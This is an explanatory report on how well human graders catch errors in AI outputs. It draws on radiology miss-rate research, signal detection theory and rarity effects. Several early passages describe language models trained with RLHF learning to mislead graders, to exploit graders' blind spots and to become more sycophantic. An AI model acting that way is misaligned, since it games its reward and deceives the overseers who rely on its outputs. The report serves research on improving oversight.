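# Who can catch a capable AI model's mistakes: evidence from expert and novice error detection

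## What graders of AI outputs do, and how missed errors are measured

Graders of AI outputs are people who judge whether an AI model's output is correct or good. Companies use their judgements to train and test models, and to decide whether a piece of work is fit to use. Graders sometimes approve an output that contains an error, and some miss far more errors than others. Radiologists, pathologists and psychologists have measured such misses for decades. AI researchers started much more recently, so much of the guidance on choosing graders is inferred from other fields.

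### Where people judge model outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. The graders never mark errors, so a wrong answer gets through if they prefer it to the alternative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two ways this happens: longer answers look more helpful, and people sometimes prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

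In professional fields, graders more often score a single piece of work against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Contractors for Mercor, a San Francisco startup that sells this kind of labour, use detailed rubrics to grade AI-written work such as financial memos and legal briefs, Fortune (2026) reported. The company says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. It pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). They include doctors, lawyers and social workers, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies they work for.

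People also review individual outputs just before someone acts on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will similarly require people to oversee high-risk AI systems. After an amendment in 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

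### Why a miss costs more in training

A grader who misses an error during training does more damage than a reviewer who lets the same error through in one output, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the grader approved. The error then recurs in later outputs, including ones that nobody checks.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain the mechanism by distinguishing whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time approves it, and what score it gets from a reward model that imitates such people. Training optimises only the score. If graders are swayed by confident rhetoric, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training then favours it whether or not the answer is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the related argument that optimisation can magnify sycophancy (the tendency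 of chatbots to agree with their users) but does not create it, so the bias must come from the reward and the human comparisons behind it.

Missed errors can do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them from training in which a program or another model checks each answer. Random mistakes by the checker mostly slowed learning. In one experiment, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. Mistakes that followed a pattern could ruin the training. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the success rate on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

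Applying these results from string-matching programs to human graders is an inference, but it seems reasonable. Errors that a grader misses at random, for example through tiredness, add noise, whereas a grader who consistently overlooks one kind of error, such as a false step in a well-written proof, has a blind spot that a model can learn to exploit during training. Adding more graders with the same blind spot would not help.

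There is less direct evidence from human graders, and critics dispute the best-known study. Wen and colleagues asked people to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions before and after RLHF. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, while the model barely improved at the task. The later ICLR Blogposts re-examination *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the model could learn little except how to sound persuasive. With full stories and a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the size of the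 effect, which the truncation probably inflated.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a grader reports. The miss rate is the rest, so a grader with a sensitivity of 70% has a miss rate of 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the grader wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that contain an error, and it can be very low: Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts it at three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. (Machine-learning papers often turn the labels round. Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a "false positive", because the person said yes to it. From the point of view of error detection it is a miss.)

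Suppose a grader checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. With a sensitivity of 70%, the grader catches 14 errors and misses 6. A false alarm rate of 5% on the 980 correct outputs adds 49 false alarms, so only about 22% of the 63 flagged outputs contain a real error. Of the 937 outputs the grader approves, 6 are wrong, an error rate of 0.6% compared with 2% before grading.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This grader judged 945 of the 1,000 outputs correctly (94.5%), but someone who approved every output without reading it would score 98%.

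A grader also has a threshold, the amount of evidence needed before reporting something. Lowering it catches more errors and raises more false alarms, and it requires no skill at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, separates the threshold from the skill. Imagine that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages, in units of their spread, is the grader's discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"). The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread:

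d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, or sensitivity, and FA is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the grader is reluctant to flag. For the grader in the example, z(H) = z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(FA) = z(0.05) = −1.645, so d′ is about 2.17 and c is about 0.56.

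Now suppose a manager complains about the six missed errors, and the grader becomes more suspicious and catches 90% of errors. If the grader's ability has not changed, d′ is still 2.17, so the false alarm rate must rise to about 19%.

| Situation | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, original threshold | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
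| 2% wrong, lower threshold, same d′ | 18 | 2 | about 184 | 9% |
| 20% wrong, original threshold | 140 | 60 | 40 | 78% |

The lower threshold catches four more errors but raises about 135 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 34 times as harmful as a false alarm. The bottom row shows how much the prevalence of errors alone changes how useful a flag is, even assuming that sensitivity stays the same when errors are rare, which may not be true.

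*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift in the threshold for rejecting recommendations among five AI models acting as overseers. Each model accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some sound and some with a planted error, accompanied by increasingly detailed accounts of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work. When the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they described, false alarms (rejections of sound recommendations) rose from 39% to 60%. Detection stayed at 99% or above, and d′ stayed between 2.2 and 2.7. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which alone would suggest that the overseers had become worse at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones. The experiment included no people, and d′ is hard to estimate precisely when the hit rate is so close to 100%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum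 and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI.

All of these measures require a reference standard, the answer that a study treats as correct. Wolfe explains why this is difficult in medicine. A patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning of the error, and even a "normal" chest X-ray is surprisingly hard for a group of radiologists to agree on. Comparisons of chatbot answers have the same problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a reward model, reports that people working without AI tools matched earlier human labels 81% of the time on objective comparisons and 76% on subjective ones. An agreement rate alone cannot show how much of the disagreement is error and how much is taste. Planting errors avoids much of the problem, since the researcher knows where they are.

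### What "expert" means

Researchers and recruiters use "expert" to mean at least four things, including having credentials, such as a medical licence or a doctorate, and having years of practice. Years of practice show how much work a person has done, but not whether they ever found out about their mistakes.

Expertise can also mean specialisation. A qualified mathematician may be a weak judge of a proof in a distant branch of maths, and the Skywork developers note that their annotators may not be experts in every type of maths and coding problem they label. People can also specialise in oversight itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know the field, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

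The remaining meaning is measured accuracy, or how well a person does on items whose answers the tester already knows. Recruiters do not always select for it. Fortune reports that Mercor's applicants submit an application and take an AI interview about their area of expertise, which staff then review. An interview can test what people know about their field without measuring how many errors they would catch in a plausible legal brief.

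Wen and colleagues describe their participants as experts, but the 35 people who judged the reading-comprehension answers were Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students by their own description. The researchers checked their skills by measuring their error rates. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, these graders misjudged between 41% and 43% of the answers, on a task where random guessing would misjudge 50%. They had three minutes per question and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so their error rate reflects the working conditions as well as their ability. Measured accuracy depends on the task and the time limit, and it does not show whether a person's confidence is well placed.

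### How grading a long answer differs from reading an image

A visible abnormality on a mammogram has a location that another reader can point to, but an error in a long answer may lie in the step between two true statements. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. They point out that earlier research mostly measured whether a judge reached the right verdict, and seldom whether the judge had found the real flaw. If only the verdict is checked, a grader who rejects a bad proof for a bad reason still scores a hit. Chen and colleagues did check the reasons, and in 98% of the hits the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

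An error can also be an omission. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a data vendor's account of its own test, describes a woman who asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on both dates she would have lived there long enough to exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a grader who only checks the sentences one by one will miss the omission.

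Fluent outputs are harder to grade. *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, by Huyen, notes that anyone can see that a gibberish summary is bad, but judging a coherent one may require reading the whole book. The model may also be better at the task than the grader. Huyen gives the example that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's maths, but few can do so in doctoral-level maths.

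A model's outputs shift towards whatever its graders approve, whereas a tumour does not adapt to the radiologist's habits. Detection can also fall simply because models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Miss rates from radiology are therefore useful as evidence that trained people overlook things, but much less useful for estimating how often a grader will miss an error in a proof.

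Unlike radiologists, graders of code and mathematics can run a program or have software check a formal proof, but these checks have limits. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, programming graders wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and a faulty program can easily pass two or three simple tests. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi note that this does not show that the statement expresses the intended problem, so someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it does.

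## Miss rates in everyday medical reading, and the effect of rare abnormalities

Published miss rates for radiologists range from about 0.1% to 35%. Most of that spread comes from researchers using different denominators, and much of the rest comes from their defining a miss differently.

### All examinations, or only the abnormal ones

The lowest figure comes from an audit of 25,104 chest X-rays at two Dutch hospitals. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran AI software on X-rays that radiologists had already reported on. The software's findings differed from the written reports for 5,289 X-rays (21.1%). A radiologist who worked for the software's vendor reviewed these differences and identified 47 reports that had left out something important for the patient. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the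 47, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. Most of the 35 reports had missed lung nodules, small spots that can turn out to be cancer.

But many of the X-rays contained nothing to miss. The software classed 69.5% of the reports at the general hospital as normal, and 50.6% at the cancer centre. Radiologists at the general hospital had overlooked a nodule in 15 of the 567 X-rays now known to show one (2.6%), and those at the cancer centre in 10 of 682 (1.5%). The cancer centre had the lower miss rate by this measure, but across all X-rays its rate of confirmed misses was more than twice the general hospital's (0.3% against 0.1%), probably because its patients had more to find.

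All these figures are minimums. The auditors re-read only the X-rays on which the software disagreed with the report, so a nodule that both missed was not counted. The vendor's radiologist also spent only about three seconds per case on average, and could not see the patient's earlier images.

Topff and colleagues also cite studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1–3% of examinations, with a mix of normal and abnormal cases similar to daily practice. The miss rate can still be much higher. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and a radiologist misses 30 of them, the miss rate is 30%, but only 3% of the examinations contain a miss.

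The sources for the common claim that radiologists miss 30% of abnormalities need checking. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, a 2007 paper by the psychologists Fleck and Mitroff, opens with the claim that radiologists miss 30% of malignancies, citing Berlin (1994) and Renfrew and colleagues (1992). Going by its title, the Renfrew paper classified 182 cases from a problem-case conference. Such a collection can show what kinds of mistakes radiologists make, but not how often they make them, because it leaves out the cases that went well.

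Breast screening offers better evidence, because many missed cancers are eventually found. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that radiologists misdiagnose 10–30% of breast cancers on screening mammograms, and Wolfe puts the share of cancers they miss at 20–30%. With three or four cancers per 1,000 women, even a 30% miss rate means only about one missed cancer per 1,000 examinations.

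### What an audit can show

Auditors of breast screening usually start from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, puts these at roughly 15–40% of the cancers in a screened population. Some of these tumours were not visible at the time of screening, so not every interval cancer is a miss.

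Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, re-examined the mammograms for 158 interval cancers from ten years of screening in a Dutch city. They judged that 26% were missed at screening through human or technical error. Another 58% were visible on X-ray at diagnosis but had shown no suspicious sign at screening, and 16% were not visible on X-ray even at diagnosis. Counting every interval cancer as a miss would have nearly quadrupled the number of misses. The share of missed cancers did not fall as the programme went on.

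Auditors also review earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was found in a later screening round. *ESR Essentials* reports that 30–50% of such cancers were already visible on the previous mammogram. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* also gives an upper figure of 50%, but notes that the findings range from minor, benign-looking marks to obvious cancers. The miss rate therefore depends on which of these findings auditors count as misses.

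Hindsight affects whether reviewers of old mammograms decide that a cancer was missed. A reviewer who knows where a tumour later grew will look there first, and may see significance in a faint shadow that any sensible radiologist would have passed over. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that estimates of the miss rate from such reviews range from 10% to 35%, and that which cancers count as missed depends on whether the reviewers knew about the later diagnosis. Auditors can reduce this bias by mixing the old mammograms with normal ones and hiding the outcomes.

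Audits also have the opposite weakness, because they count only the misses that somebody later discovers. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) point out in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* that without a biopsy or other proof, a second radiologist's opinion can establish a discrepancy but not an error. Companies that audit graders have the same problem, and it is often worse because a missed cancer tends to become apparent, while a wrong figure in a financial memo may never be noticed.

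Audits are more useful for showing what kinds of error people make. Iannessi and colleagues reproduce a 2014 classification of radiology errors by Kim and Mansfield. In the largest group, 42% of errors, the radiologist did not see a finding that was visible in retrospect. Another 22% came from satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss a further abnormality after finding one. Faulty reasoning accounted for 9%, and lack of knowledge for only 3%. Colleagues may find errors of knowledge harder to discover, so the true share could be higher. Still, most of these radiologists apparently knew enough to recognise the abnormalities they missed.

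### Experiments on rarity

Knowledgeable people might overlook visible abnormalities because they rarely encounter them. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this by having volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. Fleck and Mitroff report that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. False alarms usually fall as misses rise.

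Evans and colleagues looked for the effect among professionals at work. They took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names, and slipped them into the normal screening work of an American hospital over nine months. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had 5 to 30 years of experience and had agreed to take part. None reported noticing that a case had been planted. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a test.

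The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six test readers and the other eight by at least one of them, so all 15 were visible. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the test, but that difference could be due to chance.

| Experiment | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
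|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers | 7% (half of images) | 30% (1% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, volunteers, no corrections | 10% (half of images) | 31% (2% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, volunteers, corrections allowed | 4% (half of images) | 10% (2% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% (half of cases, test) | 30% (about 1% of cases, clinic) |

The weakness of the radiologists' experiment is that it changed both the prevalence of cancer and whether the radiologists were doing their job or taking a test. Evans and colleagues say they could not separate the two because radiologists would notice if 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues also argue that the radiologists' motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients,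 which would have worked against the observed result.

Wolfe, who took part in the study, suggests that perhaps half of the errors in screening are due to rarity. That seems to me too confident a conclusion to draw from 15 missed cancers, because it attributes nearly all of the difference between clinic and test to rarity. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because Wolfe reports similar results for specialists reading cervical smears and for newly trained airport screeners.

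### Studies that found little or no effect

In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff thought this made sense because a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and has time to reconsider, while their own volunteers answered in under three seconds.

The way Gur's group measured accuracy explains part of the conflict. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A reader who changes only their threshold moves along the curve, and the area under it stays the same. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence as a change of threshold would produce. A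 study using this measure can therefore find no loss of skill even though readers would miss more abnormalities in patients.

In other studies, the abnormalities were never very rare. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, and varied how many abnormal X-rays they told the radiologists to expect. Accuracy did not change measurably, but the lowest number the radiologists were told was 9 in 30, about a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening.

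*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), another of Gur's studies, reported on nine radiologists who read mammograms in the clinic and later read them again in a laboratory. On average they did significantly better in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and they also differed less from one another there. If rarity simply made radiologists worse, they should have done better in the laboratory. The study shows that the setting itself affects performance, so some of the difference between 12% and 30% in the study by Evans and colleagues may have nothing to do with rarity. It does not rule out a prevalence effect, because overall performance combines misses with false alarms.

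### A higher threshold or a shorter search

People might miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or because they stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found signs of both. As targets became rarer, observers raised their threshold for reporting one and took less time to decide that nothing was there. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, did not change.

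The evidence for a higher threshold is the stronger of the two. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the images contained a target with one in which few did. The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large effect. Discriminability differed by only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. The true threshold effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Results did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

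The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues fit this pattern less neatly. Applying the standard formulas to the published rates gives a d′ of about 1.79 in the test and 1.37 in the clinic. Misses rose from 12% in the test to 30% in the clinic. If only the threshold had changed, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The difference is about five of the 50 normal cases, so chance could explain much of it. Pooling 14 radiologists with different thresholds also makes d′ look lower than it is. But something besides a change in threshold, such as a less thorough search, may also have contributed.

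Radiologists search for less time when they expect fewer abnormalities. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed's group. Radiologists spent 8–10 seconds on each normal chest X-ray when they expected 9 of 30 images to be abnormal, and 17–18 seconds when they expected 22.

It is less clear whether the shorter search causes the misses. Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses in the laboratory happen because people press the wrong key. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 images for tools, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. As tools became rarer, misses rose from 10% to 31% among people without this key but only from 4% to 10% among those with it, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. People had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. But each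 group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a smaller effect. Hasty keypresses are also unlikely to explain the results from the breast clinic, where radiologists filed a report on each case.

Two other experiments suggest that giving people more time would not be enough. Fleck and Mitroff describe one in which observers got "speeding tickets" for answering too fast but still missed many rare targets. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people monitor a continuously changing display, which has no separate images to abandon early. People still missed targets more often when they were rare.

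So the threshold seems to matter more than early quitting, though these studies do not give a reliable percentage for each. The two are hard to separate because a person who stops early also answers "nothing there", and a calculation based only on right and wrong answers will count some of those answers as a higher threshold.

Raising the threshold is often sensible. Suppose a share p of all items contain an error. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a person should report an error only when

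(probability of the evidence if there is an error) ÷ (probability of the evidence if there is none) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the evidence has to favour an error by more than 1 to 1 when p is 50%, and by more than 99 to 1 when p is 1%. Evans and colleagues similarly say that it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting very unlikely events. In screening, however, a missed cancer is far more harmful than an unnecessary second examination.

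The radiologists adjusted much less than this rule would require if both mistakes were equally bad. With a d′ of 1.79, c should rise by about 2.6 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, but theirs rose by about 0.4. They may have given misses far more weight than false alarms and still missed more cancers in the clinic.

### What rarity could mean for grading

As a model improves, its graders meet fewer errors, and they may miss a larger share of those that remain. This inference extends results from image searches to judgements of text, code and proofs. Suppose the model in the earlier example improves until 0.2% of its outputs are wrong instead of 2%, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 70% to 50% because the grader applies a higher threshold for flagging errors. With d′ unchanged, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1.5%. The assumed drop in sensitivity is about as large as the drops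 in the experiments, where prevalence fell much further.

| Illustration, per 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, sensitivity 70% | 14 | 6 | 49 |
| 0.2% wrong, sensitivity still 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.2% wrong, sensitivity down to 50% | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The better model still results in fewer missed errors. A miss rate that starts at 30% can only slightly more than triple before it reaches 100%, so a tenfold fall in errors will always outweigh the increase. In this example, missed errors fall sixfold instead of tenfold.

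The greater harm is to the company's understanding of its model. The grader caught 14 errors before and catches 1 now, so anyone who measured quality by counting caught errors would conclude that the model had become 14 times as reliable, when it had become only ten times as reliable. The low count would look reassuring partly because the grader now misses half of the remaining errors.

A serious objection to carrying the effect over to graders is that it depends heavily on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger threshold shift in experiments where participants learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present, and people learn to expect none. Without feedback, the effect often shrinks or disappears. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that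 both experts and novices adjusted their thresholds to the prevalence of abnormal blood cells only when they received feedback.

Without feedback, people can instead start to flag too much when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on "prevalence-induced concept change", in which people sorted items one at a time and widened a category as its members became rarer. A grader who seldom sees a serious error might similarly start flagging trivial faults, which would lead to more false alarms rather than more misses.

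Many graders probably never learn whether their judgements were right, so the experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect on them. But graders can form expectations from other sources, such as a model's reputation or a long run of good answers. Radiologists also get only partial feedback, as Wolfe notes, and those in the breast clinic still missed more cancers there than in the test. I expect the effect to be strongest where a company regularly tells its graders how they scored on mostly sound outputs, since that would teach them that approving is usually right.

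A particular kind of error can be very rare even when errors in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. They analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

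A smaller experiment on medical images found no such pattern. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), radiologists and novices looked for three kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%. The novices missed all three about equally often, and the radiologists missed the most common kind most often. The two results may not conflict, because even the rarest lesion was more than ten times as common as the game's rarest items.

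If the game is the better guide, a grader who catches many invented citations could still miss nearly every instance of an error that appears once in a thousand answers. Planting known errors among the outputs might help, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggests that the planted targets have to share features with the real ones, which is hard to arrange for a kind of error nobody has noticed yet.

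## Laboratory experiments on why trained readers overlook visible findings

Rarity cannot explain every miss. In Evans and colleagues' test, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists still missed 12% of the cancers. Researchers have looked for other causes by recording where readers look, adding a second abnormality to an image, and putting something large in a scan while radiologists search it for something small.

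### Where readers look before they miss something

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements and distinguished three kinds of missed abnormality. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it but doesn't recognise it, and in a decision error, the reader notices it but wrongly dismisses it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, explain that researchers tell these errors apart by dwell time, or how long the gaze rests on the abnormality. They count no dwell as a search error, a brief look (usually under about one second) as a recognition error, and a longer look or several looks as a decision error. In a study of lung nodules on chest X-rays, Kundel's group classed about 30% of the misses as search errors, 25% as recognition errors and 45% as decision errors.

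The dividing line rests on the idea that people look longer at things they are weighing up. Manning, Ethell and Donovan give some evidence for this in *Detection or decision errors?*. Seven experienced radiologists searched 120 chest X-rays containing 81 nodules, and the researchers tracked the eyes of four of them. When these four correctly decided that an area was clear, they took less than a second 80% of the time. When they reported a nodule, rightly or wrongly, they had looked for longer than that in almost 80% of cases. Viewing times for the nodules they missed were more like those for the nodules they reported. They looked at 65% of the missed nodules for over a second, and the average was 3.1 seconds, about half the average for the nodules they found.

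The radiologists missed 27% of the nodules. The missed nodules were no less visible than the others, on a measure that combined size, contrast, edge sharpness and the clutter behind the nodule. Manning and colleagues concluded that most of the misses were failures of decision, and that sharper images might therefore not help much. They also suggested telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before dismissing something, the more likely they are to be wrong.

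Dwell time is only indirect evidence of what a person was thinking, though. A radiologist who looks at a nodule for two seconds may be studying the rib in front of it. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of research on images with several abnormalities, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single dwell-time cut-off will misclassify some misses. When one research group had radiologists describe their search aloud, fewer of the misses were conscious dismissals than dwell time had implied.

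Asking people afterwards where they looked is no substitute for tracking their eyes. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places they thought they had looked at. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked.

Search errors may be more common when there is more to look at. A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through. In an experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds on a scan and searched only 26.7% of the lung. Individual radiologists looked at or near 86 to 143 of the 157 nodules, so they never looked near 9% to 45% of them. They reported between 47 and 114 nodules.

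Radiologists have good reason to search only the likely places, just as someone looking for a pepper grinder ignores the kitchen floor, though both will occasionally miss what they are looking for. Wu and Wolfe note that in one CT study, the quarter of the lung that radiologists searched contained 75% of the nodules, and that experts typically look at less of an image than beginners do.

### What happens when a reader has already found something

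Satisfaction of search accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error, according to the review by Adamo and colleagues. It is hard to measure because patients with two abnormalities differ from patients with one, and their images may be more cluttered. Readers also tend to find the easier abnormality first, so the remaining one is harder on average.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, tested whether radiologists detect an abnormality less well when the image also contains another. They took images that contained a real abnormality and made a second version of each with a simulated nodule added elsewhere. They then compared how well radiologists detected the original abnormality in the two versions, ignoring their responses to the nodule. Since the original abnormality was identical in both, any difference had to come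 from the nodule. Accuracy, measured as the area under each radiologist's ROC curve, was significantly lower when the nodule was present. When the researchers pooled all the radiologists' answers into one curve, the drop in area was less certain (p = 0.08).

Twenty-five years later, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) got a different result. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays contained other abnormalities, such as rib fractures and hernias. Adding the nodule had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. At the midpoint between their strictest and most lenient thresholds, they reported 34.6% of the other abnormalities without the nodule and 29.0% with it. Their false reports of other abnormalities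 also fell, from 11.5% to 7.5%. By the standard formula, these rates give a d′ of about 0.80 without the nodule and 0.89 with it, so there is no sign that the radiologists became worse at telling abnormal from normal.

The same team reanalysed their earlier experiments and found that accuracy had fallen and the threshold had risen in those too. They say it is unclear why the loss of accuracy later disappeared, though radiologists' training and practice had changed in the meantime. They also repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day, in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), and the 2021 review lists a similar shift in threshold for that experiment.

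### Three explanations for the second miss

The oldest explanation, from the 1960s, is that readers stop too early because once they find something, they are satisfied that they understand the image. Nobody tested this for about 30 years. The first test found evidence against it, since radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one.

*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in that comparison. The total includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the first abnormality, so it can stay the same even if the radiologist spends less time searching for anything else. A 2013 chest CT study by Berbaum's group suggests that this happens. The group could see how long readers spent on different slices of a scan. When they added a conspicuous nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that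 contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others, with no significant change in the total. Most of these readers were still in training. The 2015 experiment also found no change in inspection time, but if that time included examining the nodule, the result is weak evidence that the radiologists searched the rest of the image as thoroughly as before.

Hollingworth and colleagues designed a task that separates searching from reporting. People looked for semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. A scene could contain an obvious face, a well-camouflaged one, both or neither. Participants clicked on each face they found and decided for themselves when to stop searching. Sixty people without medical training found 58.3% of the camouflaged faces when they appeared alone, but 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also contained an obvious one.

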